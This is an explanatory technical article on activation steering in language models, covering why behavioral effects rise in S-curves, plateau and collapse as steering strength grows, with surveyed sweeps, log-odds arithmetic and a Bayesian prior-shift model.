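# Why the effect of a steering vector is not proportional to its strength

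## What a steering vector adds, and what a linear effect would look like

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or editing the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. The vector points toward a concept or behavior, such as positive sentiment or refusing a request, and a coefficient, α, sets how much of the vector is added. Doubling α usually doesn't double the effect. To understand why, it helps to know what the model does with the vector after the addition and to specify which effect should double.

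### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In an example from Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, "cat" might become token number 1777 and then a long list of decimals. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. A token's list at any layer is its activation, h.

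The activation then passes through a stack of blocks (32 in Llama 2 7B), each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, so the activation for "bad" in "not too bad" can reflect the "not". The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix.

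Each of the two sublayers computes an output and adds it to the activation. The running sum, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the output of every sublayer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. A steering vector added at layer 13 therefore stays in the sum at every later layer, unless the output of a later sublayer cancels it.

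Before each sublayer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a standard size, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activation's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned constant, and LayerNorm usually adds a second learned constant. Only the copy sent to the sublayer is rescaled, so the residual stream can grow from layer to layer while the inputs to the sublayers do not.

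After the last block comes one final normalization, and then a matrix called the unembedding, which turns the activation into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(z_token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. By the formula, the logarithm of the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

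### Building the vector and adding it

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice in its current form. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

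A vector from one pair of prompts carries a lot of accidental detail about those prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; usually cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., 2024) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behavior and the other with the letter that matches its opposite. Because the question is identical, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they have in common.

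This recipe, the difference of means, has become the standard one, and sentiment shows it at its simplest. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled a movie-review template with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated") and recorded the activation at the adjective. The vector is then

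v = (average h over positive reviews) − (average h over negative reviews)

Tigges and colleagues also tried four other ways of finding a sentiment direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the direction from a logistic regression classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference of means (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.005 for a random direction. They then gave the model a very positive review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction while it finished the sentence. The completions grew steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent, though the researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range.

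Steering changes h to h + αv at a chosen layer. Experimenters usually choose the layer by trying many. For Llama 2 7B, Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. Experimenters also have to choose the token positions. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token, while Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add it at every position of the input prompt. The total amount of v added can therefore differ considerably between experiments that use the same α.

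### The linear representation hypothesis

It is a little surprising that steering works, because, as Turner and colleagues remark, adding values to loosely chosen memory locations in an ordinary program would not give sensible results. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the version that steering relies on, in which a concept's strength is the length of the activation's projection onto the concept's direction. If so, moving the activation along that direction changes the concept's strength.

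The linear representation hypothesis has several versions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three. In the subspace version, the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. Steering depends on the intervention version, in which adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts unchanged.

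Park and colleagues prove a version of the intervention reading for the vector that the unembedding acts on. Adding more of the concept's direction raises the probability of the concept without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. The theorem guarantees that the probability increases, but not that it increases linearly. Braun lists "scalability" as a separate, stronger property that a direction may or may not have. It requires the concept to vary monotonically with distance along the direction, possibly only up to a maximum beyond which moving further has little effect. A model could therefore satisfy the steering form of the hypothesis while its response to α follows almost any rising curve.

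A single direction can capture only part of the difference between a text's positive and negative versions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for matched positive and negative descriptions of 221 events, each written in four tones and for four audiences. Averaged over many pairs, the positive-minus-negative difference pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975). For an individual pair, though, that shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference. Adding v to the activation of a negative sentence therefore moves it along the direction that all such pairs share, but leaves the rest of its difference from the positive version unchanged.

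### Five quantities that could be linear in α

When someone describes steering as linear in its strength, the statement could be about any of five quantities.

At the steered layer, the activation h changes exactly linearly with the steering strength α, because each extra unit of α adds another copy of the steering vector v to h.

For activations at later layers, the matter is disputed, at least in wording. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure", in an analysis that sets normalization aside. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, objects that the stream is linear only in the outputs of the sublayers, and those outputs change as soon as their input does. After a push at one layer, every later sublayer computes from an altered activation, and the nonlinear step in the MLP and the normalization both distort the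 result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues put the two halves of this into one expression. Just before the final normalization, the steered activation is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the original activation at the steered layer and R(α) collects the rest of what the later sublayers contribute. The term αv does survive to the end, as Elhage and colleagues' picture implies. How R(α) behaves is something the architecture alone does not make simple, and much of the explanation of the steering curve turns on it and on the normalization that follows.

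The unembedding is a matrix, so logits are linear in the activation it receives, and any nonlinearity in their response to steering must arise earlier. Tan and colleagues measure steering by the logit of the answer that matches the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. They expect this difference to be closer to linear than a probability because it involves no softmax. It equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the matching answer when only the two answers are considered. They fit a straight line over seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and use the line's slope to summarize how well a vector works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that over such a narrow range, a steeper slope could mean either that a vector has a larger maximum effect or that it reaches the same maximum at a smaller coefficient.

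Many papers report probabilities instead. Panickssery and colleagues do, and so does Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, who applies the softmax to the two answer logits alone. The choice of scale can change the picture completely. Suppose, as an invented case, that an answer starts at a probability of 1 percent and that each unit of α adds exactly 2 to its log-odds:

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
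|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 99.6% |

The middle column is a perfectly straight line. The right-hand column gains 6 points, then 29, then 44, then 17, then less than 3.

The fifth quantity, judged behavior, is what most users of steering care about, and it is the furthest from the activation. The model writes free text, and a person or another model grades it. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every α and had Gemma 3 12B decide whether the concept was present in each. This kind of grading adds nonlinearity of its own. Ratings can't rise past the top of the scale, and sampling hides small changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the probabilities of concept-related tokens can climb while the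 tokens are still too rare to turn up in the samples, so the measured effect looks flat at first. Two experiments with the same model and vector could therefore show different curves, one a straight line in logit differences and the other a sharp threshold in graded text.

### Raw coefficient and relative strength

The choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the choice of vertical axis. Tan and colleagues stopped at a coefficient of 1.5, Turner and colleagues usually searched between 3 and 20, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200. These numbers are a poor measure of relative steering strength, because steering vectors differ in length and so do the activations they are added to. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) observes that papers conventionally report the raw coefficient anyway. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*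 (2026), activation lengths vary so much with depth and between model families that one fixed coefficient would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another.

Relative strength, the length of αv divided by the length of the activation it is added to, avoids the problem. Raj computes it by multiplying the average length of a steering vector at a layer by the size of α, then dividing by the average length of an activation there. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, the activations at the three steered layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the difference-of-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A coefficient of 1 therefore added a vector roughly one seventh as long as the activation.

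With a difference-of-means vector, the raw coefficient still has a natural meaning. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) draws a line through the average negative and average positive activations. The vector v runs from the negative average to the positive one, so adding it with α = 1 moves the negative average exactly onto the positive average. An activation that starts halfway between them, as a neutral sentence's might, lands half the length of v beyond the positive average. Coefficients of 3 or 5 push activations well past anything typical of the examples used to compute the vector.

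Converting to relative strength makes experiments comparable, but it cannot straighten a curve. Dividing α by a constant only stretches or shrinks the axis.

### The shape that needs explaining

A similar pattern recurs across models and methods as the coefficient α increases. The behavior barely changes at first, then changes quickly past some point and levels off. At high α, the text becomes incoherent. In an early case, Turner and colleagues found that a vector for talking about weddings produced phrases like "I don't know what i n the being of it" at a coefficient of 100. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of coefficients because larger ones produced text that both GPT-4 and human readers found worse.

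The three effects may not have a common cause. The arithmetic in the table above is enough to produce the slow start and the leveling off, even if nothing unusual happens inside the network, so it is the default explanation for those two. It doesn't explain why the sentences stop making sense.

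## What coefficient sweeps show

The first steering papers varied the coefficient mainly to find a setting that worked, so most tested a narrow range and show only part of the curve of effect against strength. In 2025, Braun listed damage to the text at high strength among the known limitations of steering vectors, citing Panickssery and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Stickland and colleagues. To see the whole curve, researchers have to test coefficients well past the useful range and measure the behavior separately from the quality of the text. Most sweeps that do both are recent.

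### Preference and utility on a log-odds scale

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure behavior and quality without generating any text. For each question they prepare two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, and compute the probability that the steered model assigns to each. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might praise the food and service and the other complain about them. Call the two probabilities P₊ and P₋. Xu and colleagues assume that each is a product of two factors: the chance that the model does the task properly, which is the same for both answers, and the chance that it favors that side of the concept. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the shared factor. Adding them recovers it, because the two preferences sum to 1. This gives two measures:

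preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose P₊ is 0.02 and P₋ is 0.01. The preference log-odds are then log 2, or 0.69, and the utility log-odds are −3.5. If stronger steering halves both probabilities, preference stays at 0.69 and utility drops to −4.2.

The sweep covered Gemma-2-9B-IT, steered at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, steered at layer 14, with questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Preference typically changed almost linearly with α for small coefficients, departed from that trend in a transitional region, and flattened beyond it. Utility peaked near α = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined and settled at a lower level. The curves looked much the same for difference-of-means vectors, vectors trained by gradient descent, and fine-tuned weight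 changes scaled up and down in place of a vector. The bend therefore doesn't depend on how one obtains v, or on adding a vector to the activations.

The default explanation does not easily account for the flat region. A probability levels off because it can't exceed 1, but log-odds have no such limit, so a flat stretch in log-odds suggests that the cause is how the network processes the vector. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, likewise found that the linear effect on log-odds breaks down at large coefficients.

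The utility measure falls if steering moves probability from the two prepared reviews to a third review that is just as fluent, so its decline probably overstates the damage to the text. A regular log-odds curve also doesn't guarantee a large change in behavior. On the psychopathy questions, unsteered Gemma scored 50 percent, and the difference-of-means vector raised this only to 53 percent, while the trained vectors reached 97 to 99 percent.

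*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a nearly linear effect from steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral foundations, such as care and authority. A linear fit had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.90 for all five, though authority's slope was less than a fifth of care's. But an R² of 0.90 is weak evidence of linearity. A straight line fitted to the six probabilities in the earlier table, which clearly form an S-curve, has an R² above 0.93. The moral-foundation curves could be mild S-curves too, or the sweep could have ended before they bent.

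### Where the behavior starts to move

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, recorded a single point on each curve, the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their steering vectors were sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An SAE is a separate network trained to break activations into a few active parts, called features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. They selected features related to refusal, tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 safety-related prompts, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

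At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, none of the 100 features reached the threshold at a coefficient of 1 or below. 23 features first reached it at 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10, and 12 never did. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never reached it. At layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 300 did, at an average coefficient of 6.7. The tested coefficients were widely spaced, so a feature listed at 5 could have reached the threshold anywhere between 3 and 5.

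A feature's effect at a small coefficient is a poor guide to its threshold, the coefficient at which the effect starts to rise sharply. Khan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.34 between the change in refusals at α = 1 and the threshold.

A somewhat better predictor of a feature's threshold is its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest other features in the same SAE, which can be computed without steering. If a neighbor has cosine c with the steered direction v, adding αv also adds about αc of the neighbor. When the neighbors also promote refusal, a smaller coefficient is enough. In the strongest case, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between this average and the threshold was −0.55. The neighbors of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. Thresholds therefore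 vary partly because the same α adds more refusal-related signal along some features than along others.

Crowding explains only part of it, though. It helped rank the features but hardly predicted the size of the threshold, and the correlation disappeared at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma. Among the features of Qwen3-8B that responded, crowding didn't even predict the order.

Other groups have also found that steering has little effect at low strengths. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calibrated the strength separately for each SAE feature because low strengths hardly changed the answers, high strengths produced nonsense or repetition, and the point between the two varied by feature. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), as the strength of the emotion vectors increased, the behavior flipped, then steering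 worked best, and then the output collapsed.

### Effects that level off while the text keeps getting worse

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, swept coefficients from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviors included personas such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, deception, formatting habits and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. For most behaviors, the trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the top of the range. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked lower and declined sooner than personas and formatting habits. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting habits, kept gaining from stronger steering.

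The position of the peak also depended on how much data went into the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more kept improving at higher ones. This would make sense if a small sample leaves accidental detail in the vector, because a larger coefficient amplifies that detail along with the concept.

In Bas and Novak's data the text got worse from the start, but with other vectors the coefficient can be raised somewhat before that happens. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to write a question about a topic and used steering alone to choose the kind of question, such as one about consequences, evidence or alternatives. For five of the seven kinds, the share of questions of the intended kind rose while fluency stayed high until larger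 coefficients. Questions about causes and about evidence lost fluency earlier. Morise chose the features in each vector partly to limit departures from a reference set of questions, which may be why most of the vectors worked at some coefficients without reducing fluency much.

A different kind of sweep keeps α fixed and varies how many tokens are steered. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. When they steered toxicity on Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition kept rising as p increased. Toxicity may be a special case, however. For fear and sadness on Llama, they had to steer 70 percent of the tokens to pass 75 percent of the full effect, which is close to proportional.

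Steering at more layers also increases the total strength of the steering. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity rose steeply once the stronger methods steered three or more layers at the same coefficient. When the researchers reduced the coefficient to keep the total strength roughly constant, perplexity stayed flat, so the damage depended on total strength rather than the number of layers.

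Some curves change direction before they collapse. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three response shapes across five traits of an AI agent. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew smoothly and then collapsed abruptly. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while stronger steering first caused formatting errors and then produced a new, stable pattern of behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no other action took its place. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, noting that steering for autonomy still worked at a coefficient of 3, while steering for deference had collapsed. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the same coefficient added a much larger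 push, and the comparison can't separate the effect of direction from that of size.

### A sweep on a production model

Only a developer can add vectors to the activations of a closed model, so sweeps on commercial models are scarce. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports one on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology and nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

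It is also surprising given Khan and colleagues' scattered thresholds, but the two groups measured different things. Khan and colleagues looked for the point where a target behavior begins, while Anthropic looked for the point where general ability fails. The gaps between the nine factors are also wide enough to hide differences between features.

Steering within the safe range did change the model's answers. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and turning up a feature for political neutrality raised that share from 32 percent to 50. Anthropic's data are less informative about the shape of the curve near zero, because the researchers estimated each probability from 10 sampled answers. They attribute the fluctuations in their plots around a factor of 0 to this sampling. With 10 samples, the estimate for a single question can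 change only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a small effect can look like no effect. The researchers would have preferred to read the probabilities directly from the model, but that required more engineering than they could do.

### Steps, averages and graders

The way researchers score a model's output can itself make the measured effect nonlinear in α. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the token with the highest logit. Suppose the token that steering favors has a logit 3 below the leading token's, and each unit of α closes the gap by 1. The output then stays the same at every α below 3 and changes abruptly above it, although the logits change linearly. A judge that answers only yes or no creates a similar step, because it counts a text that grows gradually more cheerful as unchanged until the text passes the judge's threshold.

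Choosing a tool is a discrete outcome of this kind. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered models away from the tool they would have called and toward another. For eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy jumped over a narrow range of strengths, at an estimated 0.50 to 0.61.

Averaging does the opposite and can make sharp steps look gradual. If every prompt has a sharp step but the steps fall at different coefficients, the average over prompts rises smoothly, and its slope depends on how widely the steps are spread. Among Khan and colleagues' features on Gemma-2-2B, the number past their threshold is 0 at a coefficient of 1, 23 at 2, 62 at 3, 87 at 5, and 88 at both 10 and 20. These counts rise slowly, then steeply, then level off like a typical steering curve, even though each feature is counted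 only as past its threshold or not.

Averages of graded text can hide steps in the same way. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* set its thresholds where the judge's average score was 30 out of 100, but individual answers were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, so the average describes a mixture of the two better than it describes a typical answer. Averages can also hide reversals. Braun stresses that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and move others in the wrong direction. Distinguishing a gradual response from a mixture of steps requires plotting each prompt separately.

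At the high end of a sweep, the score given to garbled text depends on the grader. Khan and colleagues used a phrase-matching classifier, which gives garbled text a 0 because the text contains no refusal phrase. At a coefficient of 20, the classifier agreed with an independent judge only half the time. Before scoring, they filtered out the most degenerate outputs, about 24 percent of all outputs at layer 20. Without a filter, a refusal curve could turn downward just because the text was garbled. On a test with two answer options, the same breakdown appears as a drift toward chance, as Bigelow and colleagues saw at very large coefficients. Morise's judge had to assign every text, readable or not, to one of the seven kinds of question, so he scored fluency separately.

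Bas and Novak found an inverted U, which may turn downward because the generated text becomes incoherent, making a persona such as a pirate hard for a judge to detect. When Xu and colleagues measured preference on prepared answers instead of generated text, the curve typically flattened out at high coefficients. The two studies also used different models and vectors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

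Perplexity can miss damage altogether. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) made 23 models more repetitive by scaling up part of their activations. The repetition rate rose and then began to level off, while the median change in perplexity was small. In one small Qwen model, perplexity even fell as repetition increased sharply, which the paper takes as evidence against general degradation. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop would also produce low perplexity where researchers compute it on the generated text. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured repetition directly and found that it rose from 0.09 to as much as 0.74 in the conditions where a steered Qwen model's coherence collapsed.

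Output length also matters, because a long text gives a small change many chances to show. If a concept word has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing at each token, and the tokens are independent, it has about a 12 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 tokens. That chance rises to 72 percent at 1 percent per token and 99.9 percent at 5 percent per token. If a judge checks only whether the concept is present, the curve would rise and level off while the probability per token was still low.

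Steering can also change the length of answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. If a given word had a fixed 0.1 percent chance of appearing at each token, the added length alone would raise the chance of seeing it at least once from 30 percent to 63 percent.

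### Build-up over generated tokens

Real tokens aren't independent, because the model generates each one based on the text so far. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested how much of the effect of steering depends on continuing to steer. Their method, prefix steering, adds the vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, and then stops. In one example, they steered only the last token of a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid. The model wrote "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further steering.

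On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only a short prefix with steering every token. They measured safety on harmful requests from HarmBench and ability on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Steering a short prefix kept most of the safety effect of full steering and reduced accuracy less. This pattern generally held across four models and five tasks, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. A higher coefficient could partly make up for a shorter prefix. With full steering, a higher coefficient added little safety and reduced accuracy a lot.

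They also worked out how strength and duration trade off inside one attention head, the unit that collects information from earlier tokens. Suppose a set of tokens each receives λv. If attention weights don't change, pushing a single token j by βv has the same effect on the head's output when

β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered tokens) / (attention weight on token j)

If 128 tokens get equal attention and each receives 0.1 times the vector, the matching coefficient for steering just one of them is 12.8. In the actual model, where attention weights change, the predicted β still gave the closest match on average among the values tested. Matching one head's output doesn't guarantee the same behavior, since repeated steering also alters everything the model computes later. But the formula does quantify how much the dose can differ between experiments that use the same α at different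 token positions.

Prefix steering also suggests why whole answers tend to flip when the coefficient changes slightly. Once the first word is "Sorry", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, so a small shift in the probability of one early token can change hundreds of later ones. This would produce the two clusters of scores that averages hide.

Zhu and Zhu leave open what carries the effect forward after steering stops. It could be the text, with each steered word making the next one more likely, or it could be an altered internal state that affects later tokens through attention. Giving an unsteered model the same opening words would help distinguish these explanations. The text is a natural explanation for refusals but a less obvious one for another of their results, in which steering at the start of a mathematics problem changed how the model formatted its final answer, even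 though the reasoning in between need not have mentioned the format.

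## How a steady shift in log-odds becomes a curved probability

In the earlier table, each unit of α added 2 to an answer's log-odds, and the probability followed an S-curve. From a baseline of 2 percent instead of 1, the same shift gives probabilities of 13, 53, 89 and 98 percent as α goes from 1 to 4.

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The model starts at odds of 1 to 49, a probability of 2%, so this raises the probability only to about 13%. When the probability is already near 100%, the same multiplication raises it only slightly, because the other answer's probability is close to zero and can't fall much further.

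Write b for the log-odds at α = 0 and a for the log-odds that each unit of α adds. Then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + aα)))

When log-odds shift steadily with steering strength, the probability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Its slope is a × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. The slope is greatest at a probability of 50 percent and about one-thirteenth as large at 2 percent.

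Changing the baseline b shifts the curve along the α axis without changing its shape. The curve crosses 50 percent at α = −b/a. If a is 2, an answer that starts at 20 percent reaches 50 percent at α = 0.7, one that starts at 2 percent at α = 1.9, and one that starts at 0.1 percent at α = 3.5. A vector can therefore look strong on one prompt and ineffective on another, even though it shifts the log-odds of both by the same amount.

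The shift in log-odds needed to reach a threshold, such as the 10-point rise in refusals that Khan and colleagues used, also depends on the baseline. Going from 2 to 12 percent takes a shift of 1.9, while going from 40 to 50 percent takes only 0.4. All the features they tested on a given model started from the same baseline, so this effect can't explain the spread among those features, but it would distort a comparison between models or sets of prompts with different baselines.

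The rest is arithmetic once α adds a constant amount to the log-odds. Whether it does is a question about the network.

### Steering as a shift in the prior

Bigelow and colleagues derive the constant shift from the linear representation hypothesis, and test it together with another way of changing behavior, which is to put examples in the prompt. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and answering accordingly. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

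log-odds after the prompt = log-odds before the prompt (the prior) + evidence from the prompt

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that an activation h is a sum of concept directions, nearly at right angles to each other, and that a linear readout, w·h plus a constant, gives the log-odds of the concept. Adding a steering vector v with strength α replaces h with h + αv, which adds α(w·v) to the log-odds. Neither w nor v depends on the prompt, so every prompt gets the same addition, which they interpret as a change to the prior.

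Each example in the prompt shows a question answered as the persona would answer it. An ideal reasoner would give every example equal weight, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from each further example, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the evidence as γN^(1−k), where γ and k are constants to estimate. If k is 0.5, four times as many examples carry twice the evidence. The full model is

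log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−k)

They tested it on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that merely favored "Yes" would not make the answers match the persona more often. They read the probabilities of the two words directly from the model. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, and the steering used difference-of-means vectors at the layer that responded best in a preliminary test. For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, each taken over 100 random sequences of examples.

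Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities for coefficients left out of the fit was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which Llama had to learn scrambled sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tends to show.

These correlations are less demanding than they look. Many of the measured probabilities sit on a plateau near 1, and most of the left-out coefficients lie between fitted ones, so quite a few S-shaped surfaces would score well. Predicting where the behavior switches is harder. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely answer:

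N* = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/(1−k))

Predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

An invented case shows how sudden the switch can be. Let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the persona reaches a probability of 50 percent after 36 examples. That number falls to 16 at α = 1, 4 at α = 2 and 0 at α = 3. With no examples in the prompt, raising α from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, which an experimenter could easily miss. With 16 examples, the same change moves it from 12 to 50 percent. Steering that looks harmless on short prompts could therefore flip the behavior on long ones. Bigelow and colleagues relate this to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers.

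The fit is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds, at least on average. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because the prior and the evidence are added together, and the equation would be the same if steering supplied a fixed amount of evidence instead of changing the prior. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model describes averages better than raw data, so the fit doesn't establish that any single prompt follows the equation.

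The equation also holds only over a limited range. In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-curve held for coefficients between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. At larger coefficients, the probability drifted toward 50 percent, even when the prompt was full of examples. The equation does not predict this drift, because a larger α can only push the probability closer to 100 percent. At 50 percent the log-odds are zero, so very strong steering cancels both its own effect and that of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues suspect that the activation has left the region where the concept readout is meaningful, which is a form of the off-manifold explanation.

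*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* separately tests whether context changes only the baseline, b. The study varied the strength of the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setup with tools and formatting instructions. If the setting changes only b, the curve should slide along the α axis and keep its height and steepness. In all five combinations of model and behavior in the main test, sliding the curve fitted better than stretching it vertically. For one behavior in Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint moved from a coefficient of 33 in chat to 21 in the agent setup. In three of the five cases, however, the gap between the two curves was different at the 25 percent and 75 percent levels, and the logistic form was the best-fitting S-curve in only one. Context evidently does more than shift b, although that shift seems to be the larger part of its effect.

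### From two answers to a whole vocabulary

With two possible answers, any probability one gains comes from the other. But a language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, and steering changes each token's logit by a different amount. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the consequences in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

They adapt their model from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024), which studies how training on next-token prediction arranges a model's internal vectors. The simplified model has no attention, MLP or normalization. Each context has its own vector h, which training can place anywhere, and a single matrix turns h into logits. The justification for letting h vary freely is that a large network is flexible enough to fit almost any set of next-token probabilities.

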